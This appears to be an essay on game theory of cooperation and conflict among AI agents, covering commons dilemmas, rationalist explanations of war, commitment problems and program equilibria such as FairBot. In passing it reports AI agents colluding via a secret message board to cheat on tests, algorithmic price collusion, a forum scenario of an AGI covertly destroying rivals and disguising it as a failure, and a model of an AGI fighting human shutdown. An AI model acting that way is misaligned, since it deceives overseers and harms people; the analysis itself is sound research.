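If all ten take the extra unit, each loses 1. But if nine take it, the tenth loses 1.8 by abstaining and only 1 by joining in. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, which writers on the environment call a tragedy of the commons. Four of the ten could also profit as a group, gaining 0.2 each while the other six lose 0.8 each, so an agreement among some of the AI systems could be worse for the rest than no agreement.

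Repetition helps here too. If everyone holds back until someone takes extra, and then everyone takes extra forever, cheating brings 0.8 once and −1 every day afterwards. Holding back is better when δ is at least 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, which is below the threshold for the loading bay. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that larger groups do not need more patience for this kind of threat to work, as long as everyone sees everything the others do.

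That condition is hard to meet. If the managers can see only the water level, which also depends on the weather, they can't tell whether anyone took more, or who. Each user's effect on a shared signal like this shrinks as the group grows, and Wolitzky reports that cooperation then requires either great patience or much more information about individuals. Punishing the whole group for a low reading is especially weak, since it works in a large group only if the players are almost infinitely patient.

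Checking individuals works better. If an inspector catches one cheat in ten, a fine of more than 8 makes taking the extra unit unprofitable, because the expected fine exceeds the 0.8 gained. But somebody has to do the inspecting, and everyone would prefer to leave that to somebody else.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that real communities have solved this problem. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fines offenders keeps half the money, so he has a reason to check. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) draw on Ostrom's work in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* to list what sustains large-scale cooperation: enforceable rules, reputations, repeated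 dealings with identifiable partners, penalties, and ways to revise the rules. They add that many institutions fail and many take centuries to become stable.

Penalties also depend on who can put pressure on whom. Wolitzky describes a study of rural western Kenya which found that ethnically mixed areas took worse care of their wells than others, and that their school committees were less likely to press parents who were behind on fees. The researchers concluded that people could punish free-riders within their own ethnic group but not across groups. If AI systems could easily penalise one another but people could not effectively penalise them, AI systems might keep agreements with each other and break those with people.

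Ostrom's villagers also could not change their names. On a website, a seller with a bad rating can often leave and return under a new one, and an AI agent could do so in seconds. A common defence is to make newcomers accept poor terms until they have proved themselves. Some loss of this kind is needed to keep cheats from starting afresh. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) studies games in which a player can abandon one partner and start again with another. It calls the early stage of poor terms "hazing" and finds that some cooperative equilibria need less of it than others.

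### Does cooperation come with capability?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that making AI more capable will not make it cooperative. They define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and they say this depends on the way many parties adapt to each other, not on the skill of any one of them. They call today's training methods "solipsistic" because they mostly prepare a system for a world that does not react to it. In one of their imagined examples, competing AI assistants make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants overbook in response, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

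Trivedi and colleagues' central claim is that exploiting a pattern can destroy it. A scheduling system trained on last year's records might learn that Ben's van arrives at 7:00 and send Ana's at 6:45. Ben then switches to 6:30, and the records no longer predict when he arrives. In the payoff table, going early gains Ana 2 while Ben's behaviour stays fixed, but his response lowers her payoff by 4, leaving her 2 worse off. Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version, in which a system that does better on past data does worse in use if other agents' responses are strong and harmful enough.

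The proof assumes that the responses are harmful. In a repeated game, Ben's ability to respond also deters Ana from breaking the timetable, and a system that anticipated his response would have kept to it. More capable systems might therefore avoid many of these failures by foreseeing them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that prediction has limits, because other agents react to being predicted, and an agent that models them must also model their models of it, and so on without end. They point to financial markets, where decades of better forecasting have not produced reliable long-range predictions, because traders act on any forecast that works.

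Even perfect foresight would not settle which equilibrium to choose. If Ben regularly takes the bay unopposed three mornings out of five, Ana can predict his behaviour perfectly and still get a payoff of only 1.2, and a cleverer Ben has no reason to give up his 4.2. The thesis is convincing on this point, but less so as a general claim that capability does not help, partly because defining cooperation as a social process already rules out its being a skill that a single system could have.

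Ability might help agents cooperate through communication. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) calculates a different threshold for δ when players can talk before choosing their strategies, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory. Language models talk fluently, so they could at least propose the fair timetable, though Ben could still refuse it.

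Competition might also encourage cooperation, if users and regulators abandoned AI systems that behaved badly. Trivedi and colleagues accept that selection can favour cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating. But they argue that AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and that companies can retrain them or run them through shell firms that hide who is responsible. Designers could reduce these obstacles, for example by giving agents lasting identities, but greater intelligence would not automatically remove them.

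Whether capability helps depends on the kind of failure, and Hammond and colleagues distinguish three. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it. Conflict, in their broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would leave at least one of them better off and none worse off, as when Ana and Ben race for the bay. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else or that people do not want.

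Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American rules for making way for an ambulance, which require drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so a single message about which way to move would have been enough. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other.

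Conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed. The algorithms may have learned not to undercut each other, at drivers' expense. The folk theorem allows this outcome among patient rivals. The OpenAI agents that used a secret message board in July to cheat on their tests also worked together well, but this harmed their testers and Hugging Face.

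## Why would intelligent agents ever fight if fighting is wasteful?

A price war between Ana and Ben would cost them both money. If they could foresee how it would end, they could agree to that outcome at the start and save the money. Wars between states raise the same puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who let others suffer the losses, and asked why two sensible governments would ever fight.

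### A deal that beats war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory or a group of data centres. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both do better under a peaceful split that gives A a share *x* whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

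Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Those add up to 0.8, because fighting wastes the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both.

This remains true when one side has a lot to gain by fighting. If A holds only 0.2 of the prize today, war looks attractive to it, but B would rather hand over another 0.35 than fight. Fearon also thinks the lack of a world government is not enough to explain war. It leaves states free to fight, but also free to make a less wasteful deal, so we still need to know why they fail to make one. He considers three possible reasons: the sides have secrets, they can't rely on each other's promises, or the prize can't be divided.

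### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose a war would do B either 0.1 or 0.3 worth of damage, and only B knows which. B will let A have up to 0.7 of the prize before fighting if the damage would be 0.1, and up to 0.9 if it would be 0.3. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9 and risk a war worth 0.5 to it. Demanding 0.9 gives A more on average if A thinks the damage to B is more likely to be 0.3 than 0.1. If A makes that demand and the damage would actually be 0.1, B fights.

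A has no reason to believe B if B simply says that its cost is low, because B would say the same if its cost were high, to get A to demand 0.2 less. To convince A, B has to do something that a bluffer would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself start a war. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, as Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

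Two sides can also disagree about who would win. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 95% and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, Russia would have wanted at least 85% of the prize and Japan at least 40%, which together exceed the whole prize. Japan knew better than Russia how good its army had become. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for this, and revealing its war plans to convince them would have made winning harder.

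### What no bargaining procedure can do

A cleverly designed procedure might remove the temptation to bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in a very simple case. One party owns an object that another might buy. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the probabilities for the other. The two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and any value within each range could occur. No bargaining procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

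- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value is.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

Dropping the first condition does not help. Two parties who reach an outcome in equilibrium by haggling and bluffing could reach the same outcome by honestly reporting their values to a mediator who then haggles for them. The theorem therefore covers every kind of bargaining.

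Buyers gain by understating their value and sellers by overstating theirs, so a procedure has to reward both for telling the truth. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, trading whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does would produce an average combined gain of 1/6. The rewards would cost twice that, so an outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6.

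Suppose an AI system owns an hour of computer time that is worth 0.4 to it and 0.6 to another system. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. No other procedure does better on average for the distribution of values they assume. Trade happens only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4, so the parties miss 44% of the worthwhile trades. They still get 84% of the possible gains because most of the missed trades are small.

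The theorem already assumes perfectly rational parties, so making them more intelligent would not help. But it concerns missed trades, which are much less harmful than wars, and its conclusion depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. For example, if the object can only be worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The theorem also assumes that neither party can prove what the object is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues use the theorem to illustrate how bargaining between AI agents could fail. They expect that as these agents get better at communicating, their reasons for keeping secrets will become a bigger obstacle than limits on communication.

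### Promises that a stronger side would break

Secrets explain some wars poorly. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows the other's strength and determination, but many such wars last much longer. During 1939, Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, and this made it more willing to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses these cases to argue for a different cause, the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. A deal would benefit all sides but fails because someone cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

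Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of four periods, and the winner of a war takes the prize in every remaining period. B would win a war in the first period with probability 0.4. From the second period on, A will be much stronger, and B's chance will be only 0.1. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens.

| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 2.3 | 1.5 |
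| B gets 0.4 in every period | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| B gets the whole prize now, and A takes all it can later | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Fighting now gives B 0.4 × 4 − 0.1, or 1.5. Both sides would prefer a steady 60–40 split to fighting now. But once A is stronger, that split would give it only 1.8 over the last three periods, while a war would give it 2.6 (0.9 × 3 − 0.1). A would therefore demand more, and B would have to accept, because fighting then would get it only 0.2 (0.1 × 3 − 0.1). Even if A gives B everything in the first period to prevent a war, peace is worth only 1.2 to B (1 + 0.2). Under Powell's own formula, A can also promise B everything beyond the 2.6 A could win by fighting later, which would give B 0.4 later and 1.4 in all. That is still less than 1.5, so B attacks.

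B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger. Fearon stresses that B need not expect A to attack it later. Neither side has misjudged the odds or the other's intentions. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this kind.

A smaller shift in power would not have caused the war. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, peace could be worth up to 1.8 to B (1 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.1). With these numbers, B attacks only if its later chance is below 0.2, or below about 0.13 by Powell's formula. A could also avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and compensated their neighbours.

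Sometimes the prize is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Data centres might be another example, since an AI system that gave some up would have fewer to use in resisting the next demand. Powell finds that such concessions lead to war only if one of them causes a large jump in the other side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

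### Prizes that nobody can divide

Agents might fight over something they can't divide. France and Prussia, for example, went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon thinks this explanation is possible but rarely convincing, because the side that gives way can take money or a concession on something else, or the two can take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts.

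Powell goes further and argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is also one of commitment. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6, the same chance it would have in a war. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth only 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. But if A loses the lottery, it has nothing, and going to war would still be worth 0.5 to it. The lottery therefore prevents war only if each side trusts the other to accept a loss.

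The lottery also helps agents that like to gamble. If A and B were the convex agents described earlier, which value a share *x* at *x*², A would need 71% of the prize to match the value of war and B would need 55%. No split could satisfy both, but the lottery would. Unusual attitudes to risk would therefore not force AI systems to fight, provided they could trust each other to honour the result.

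### What better information could change

AI might make disagreements about who would win less common. Fearon notes that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so better forecasts would help wherever the evidence is public. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. One of its examples is a war simulator that both sides trust. If A wins 60% of the simulated wars, the two sides can run the simulator once more and let that run decide who gets the territory, which is Powell's lottery run by a computer. However, the simulator needs information about the strength of each side's forces, which the sides have reasons to hide.

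Inspections could show a rival how strong a country is, but they can also expose its weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that is stronger than its rival thinks but has a weak point in one of two places. The rival will not guess which place to attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors would learn both the country's strength and the location of its weak point. The country therefore keeps them out, the rival offers too little to settle the dispute, and they go to war.

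DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side disclose its secrets conditionally. Each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. The program reveals its side's secrets only if the other program will do the same and carry out the agreed deal, which here includes leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that these programs can sustain any achievable outcome that is at least as good for each party as being punished, including the perfectly efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. The two theorems are consistent because parties in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model can stay silent but cannot lie.

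DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for the model to apply. Revealing a program's code may also reveal secrets stored in it, so they suggest putting copies of both systems in a sealed box, where the copies can inspect each other but can report only what their programs have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. Someone would still have to build a box that both sides trusted, and systems from different developers might not understand each other's commitments.

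More information can also make fighting more likely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an attacker that holds back from a major attack because it cannot tell whether a defender is weak or strong. The defender then gets an AI that can prove the defender's strength. A strong defender's AI will do so, which lets the attacker infer that a defender without such proof is weak, and attack it. The AI could protect a weak defender by promising never to reveal the defender's strength, but it would have a reason to break that promise whenever the defender was strong.

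Even if A and B had no secrets from each other, they would still have to choose a point between 0.5 and 0.7. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists differing ideas of fairness as one reason intelligent agents may fail to agree. A might insist on 0.65 because it is stronger, and B on an even split because it thinks equality is fair. The paper also lists incompatible threats, which are a particular danger if each side rushes to commit first.

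### Faster changes in power

Better information does not help B in the four-period example, because B already knows everything. AI could make B's problem worse by changing the balance of power faster. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources. B's chance falls from 40% to 10% when A goes from 1.5 times as strong as B to nine times as strong. If A's relative strength grows by 2% a year, this change takes about 90 years, and the two sides have many chances to adjust their deal. If A's relative strength doubles every year, the change takes about two and a half years. Rapid growth is much less dangerous if both sides grow at similar rates.

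*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. A government has the most reason to race for superintelligence if it expects a decisive military advantage from it. But a rival that expects the same has a reason to go to war before it loses the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that war is likely: policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. The second reason seems likely to last longer, because each new AI achievement makes superintelligence a little harder to dismiss.

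The country in the lead could promise not to abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might make such a promise believable. Convincing rivals would take a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs if they were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. If they were unsure, modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. In the four-period example, B needs to gain only a little more than 0.3 from A's restraint to prefer peace.

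### Would AGIs strike each other first?

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other to stay peaceful. Repeated dealings helped Ana and Ben, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the shooter.

No peaceful split is stable if striking first, rather than second, raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose each side's cost is still 0.1. If A wins with probability 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does, the gap is 0.1, which is less than the combined cost of 0.2, and any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 of the prize is stable. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 0.65 of the prize to make peace worthwhile and B needs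 at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

A. Nobody, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that war between AGIs is a near certainty. In the writer's scenario, an AGI would secretly map a rival's computers and backups, wait until it could destroy them all at once, and disguise the result as a technical failure. The writer accepts that some AGIs might prefer to cooperate, but says that a single "hunter-killer" AGI would force all the others to attack first.

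For this to be right, several things have to be true:

- The attacker can find and destroy every copy of its rival, or at least keep any survivors from recovering.
- The attack costs little, and nobody retaliates, including people and other AGIs.
- The AGIs have no way to make an agreement that they can all trust.
- The presence of one aggressor makes it best for peaceful AGIs to attack each other too.

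The first two would give a very large advantage to whoever strikes first. If an AGI would win with probability 0.95 by attacking and 0.05 if attacked, peace would require the combined losses from fighting to exceed 0.9 of the prize's value. But software is easy to copy and hide, and A. Nobody admits that complete destruction would be hard to guarantee. A surviving copy that could retaliate would reduce the attacker's chances of winning and increase its losses.

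The last assumption is the weakest. If nine AGIs want peace and a tenth is trying to destroy its rivals, the nine would do better to defend themselves together than to attack one another, which would help the tenth. Joint defense is harder if they can't tell which one is the aggressor, but suspicion still has to be strong before it justifies an attack. Suppose two AGIs will split a prize worth 1 equally if neither attacks. If one attacks first, it wins the whole prize with probability 0.55 and the other wins it with probability 0.45, but the war reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.45 on average, while waiting is worth 0.5 if the other is peaceful and 0.35 if it attacks. An AGI should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is above one third.

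The writer A. Nobody compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons. But the fear surrounding those weapons led to an arms race, not a pre-emptive nuclear war. Fearon doubts that the pure gunslinger problem explains even the outbreak of war in 1914, because the same governments had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides can trust.

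The cost of staying armed could matter more to AI systems than the fear of a sudden attack. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union forever would "either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Suppose A and B split a prize of 1 in each of 100 periods, 60–40 in A's favour, and each must spend 0.2 a period on defence. This armed peace is worth 40 to A. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and the winner keeps the whole prize and no longer needs defences, war is worth 60 to A minus the cost of fighting. A therefore prefers war if fighting costs less than 20. Over ten periods, that threshold falls to 2. An AI that expects to run for centuries might therefore prefer a decisive war to an armed peace.

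People and an AGI could face the gunslingers' problem too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust the AGI or shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting, people have reason to shut it down first, and conflict is the only equilibrium. If it would do worse by fighting, trust and cooperation can also be an equilibrium. The model treats the AGI's incentive as fixed and known. In practice, an AGI that would lose a fight this year might win one next year, which would put the people deciding whether to trust it in B's position in the first of the four periods.

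## Can AI agents make binding agreements that humans cannot?

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if each could see how the other would decide. People can't read each other's minds, but an AI agent is software that another agent might be able to read. Selfish agents that can read each other could reach deals that people in their position could not, even if they will never meet again. This possibility is the strongest theoretical support for premise 4.

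### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player hands in a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose Ana and Ben both hand in the following program for the last morning before their street closes:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep to the timetable. Otherwise, go early.*

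Each program finds that the other is identical and keeps to the timetable, so each owner earns 3. If Ana submits a different program, Ben's program detects the difference and sends his van early, which leaves her with at most 1. The same is true for Ben, so neither can gain by changing programs alone. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium among programs that can read each other's code before acting.

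Going early would still earn Ana more if Ben's move were fixed, but his program responds to hers. The punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so the arrangement works even if there is no second morning and neither of them cares about later earnings.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games: any outcome that the players can produce by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. As in repeated games, this includes the lopsided deal that gives Ana 1.2 on average and Ben 4.2. Both owners could submit a program that keeps Ana to the timetable but sends Ben's van early with a probability of 60%, and that goes early as punishment if the other owner's program is different. Two programs that always go early are also an equilibrium.

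Checking for copies is also very fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that one extra space would break the arrangement. Rewording the program as "if the programs differ, go early; otherwise, keep to the timetable" would also break it, even though the meaning is the same. Ana and Ben could agree on the exact text in advance, but developers who write complicated programs independently will not produce identical ones.

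### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of comparing the programs' texts. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

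Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This circular requirement can be met because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then goes as follows:

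1. Suppose that a proof of P exists.
2. Each FairBot can then prove that the other will cooperate.
3. Their code tells them to cooperate in that case, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P.
6. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The two programs need not have the same text, or even use the same programming language.

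Löb's theorem can also prevent cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) examine a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other. If P is now the statement "both defect", a proof of P would make both defect, so the same six steps show that P is provable. The more trusting rule produces the worse result, which suggests that designers can't rely on intuition to predict how such agents will behave.

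FairBot has no limit on how long it searches, so no real computer could run it. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. A low limit is dangerous for the trusting program. If it can check only proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is so short. A low limit is safer for FairBot, which defects when it finds no proof within the limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) gave computer-checked proofs of results like these and settled the open question of what happens when a trusting program meets a FairBot with a limit.

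Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is too generous, because it cooperates even with programs that cooperate with everyone. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits any program that never retaliates. If Ana used it against one of Pinker's shmoos, she would get 5 every morning and the shmoo would get nothing. Agents that can read each other may therefore cooperate with their equals and still exploit defenceless agents.

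### Cooperation by simulation

If an agent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. Running the network to see what it does is easier. But if two agents each run the other, each run starts another run, and the process never ends.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a little unconditional trust. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and does the same. Suppose Ana and Ben both use this program with an ε of 10%. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. Ana's run might go like this:

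1. Ana's program draws 0.62, so it simulates Ben's program.
2. The simulation of Ben's program draws 0.35, so it simulates Ana's program.
3. The simulation of Ana's program draws 0.04, so it keeps to the timetable.
4. The simulation of Ben's program copies that move.
5. Ana's real program copies it too, and her van keeps to the timetable.

Ben's program draws its own numbers but reaches the same result, because a chain of simulations ends only when one of them cooperates outright. The average chain contains nine simulations, and about 0.5% of chains (0.9⁵⁰) contain 50 or more.

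Ana does worse by cheating. If her program always goes early, Ben's keeps to the timetable only when it cooperates outright, so she earns 1.4 on average (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1). If it instead goes early in a small fraction *q* of runs, she gains 2 in about *q* of cases, but Ben's program copies her cheating in about (1 − ε) × *q* of cases, each of which lowers her payoff by 3. She therefore loses overall if 3 × (1 − ε) is more than 2, that is, if ε is below one third. The limit depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, a successful cheat earns only 4, so the limit is two thirds.

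The table shows what each design does when it meets four kinds of program.

| | An exact copy | A reworded copy | A program that always keeps to the timetable | A program that always goes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checker** | Keeps to the timetable | Goes early | Goes early | Goes early |
| **FairBot** | Keeps to the timetable | Keeps to the timetable | Keeps to the timetable | Goes early |
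| **PrudentBot** | Keeps to the timetable | Keeps to the timetable | Goes early | Goes early |
| **Oesterheld's program** | Keeps to the timetable | Keeps to the timetable | Keeps to the timetable | Usually goes early |

Developers might choose different designs without consulting each other. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and his own program all cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that his program will cooperate with a program that cheats. The copy-checker does not cooperate with any of them.

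Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has to simulate two others, and each of those has to simulate two more. With an ε of 10%, every simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones, so the process may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, so their simulations stop at the same depth. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its guaranteed minimum. Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

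### Agents that know they are alike

Two agents may know that they are similar without being able to read each other's code. The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players in this position should both cooperate, an idea he called superrationality. Just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer, two similar reasoners facing the same dilemma should expect to make the same choice. This is a form of evidential reasoning, so it faces the usual objection that one player's choice does not cause the other's. Program equilibrium avoids this objection because Ben's program responds to the text of Ana's.

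*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines similarity as the chance, *b*, that the other player will follow if you change your strategy. When *b* is 0, the paper's equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and they choose the strategy that is best for each of them if they all use it. In the loading bay game, if Ana goes early slightly more often, she gains 2 each extra time, but Ben follows with probability *b*, and his going early costs her 3. Keeping to the timetable is therefore stable if *b* is at least two thirds. To keep to it out of goodwill alone, Ana would need to value Ben's payoff at least two thirds as much as her own. Similarity could therefore sustain the same cooperation among agents that have no goodwill.

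Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight models defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores. The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs and seldom about the common good.

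This cooperation is poorly grounded. A model has to guess what its partner will do if the two don't think alike. With the loading bay's payoffs, cooperating is the better choice above a similarity of one third if a partner that doesn't match will always defect, but only above five sevenths if it will do the opposite of whatever the model does. Three of the models cooperated after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, and an agent that trusts such scores would be easy to exploit.

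### Merging two goals into one

Agents could also replace themselves with a single system that serves all of them. Ana's and Ben's schedulers might hand both vans to a new system that maximises

*w* × (Ana's earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (Ben's earnings)

If *w* is one half, keeping both vans to the timetable scores 3, sending one early scores 2.5, and sending both early scores 1. So the merged system keeps both vans to the timetable, and no rival is left to cheat it. It does the same for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. If *w* is 0.7, it sends Ana's van early every morning while Ben's waits. A merger can therefore end the competition for the bay, but the two sides still have to bargain over *w*.

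Fixed weights also become inefficient when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose two AI systems merge and pool their computers, but disagree about whether electricity prices will rise. Each is 80% sure it is right. An equal split would give each half the computers whatever happened. But if both value every computer equally, both would prefer to give the whole pool to whichever turns out to be right, because each expects to get 80% of it on average.

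Critch proved a general version of this in 2017. If no other plan would look better to both parties by their own beliefs, the merged system must give more weight to whichever party predicts events better. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened. In the example, the more accurate party's weight rises from 50% to 80% after one prediction, and to 94% after a second with the same result.

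A merger could begin as cooperative control and end with one party's goals dominating, even though both parties agreed to its terms. By then the losing party would want to withdraw, so the merger works only if neither party can undo it and neither has kept its old system in reserve.

### Which program is really running?

Ben's program can respond to Ana's only if the text it reads is the program that will control her van. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs both programs. Without that computer, Ana could show Ben a FairBot and run something else, or phone her driver with different orders. Comparing two files is easy, but showing that a file controls a van or a missile, and that nobody can override it, requires inspecting hardware and people.

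People already make some agreements of this kind. Critch and colleagues note that one company can read another's bylaws, and courts can hold companies to their contracts. AI agents would have the greatest advantage over people where no court can enforce a deal but each side can verify the other's software. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem "a proof of concept", which seems right because nobody can yet read a large neural network the way FairBot reads a short program.

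Partial inspection may still help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only a probability for each program the other might be. A real agent might estimate these probabilities by asking the other agent questions or learning which company made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others.

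### Threats and races to commit

Agents that can bind themselves must still choose among many possible deals. Suppose two vans meet head-on in an alley. Each driver can insist on going first or give way, and they crash if both insist.

| | Ben insists | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Ana gives way** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

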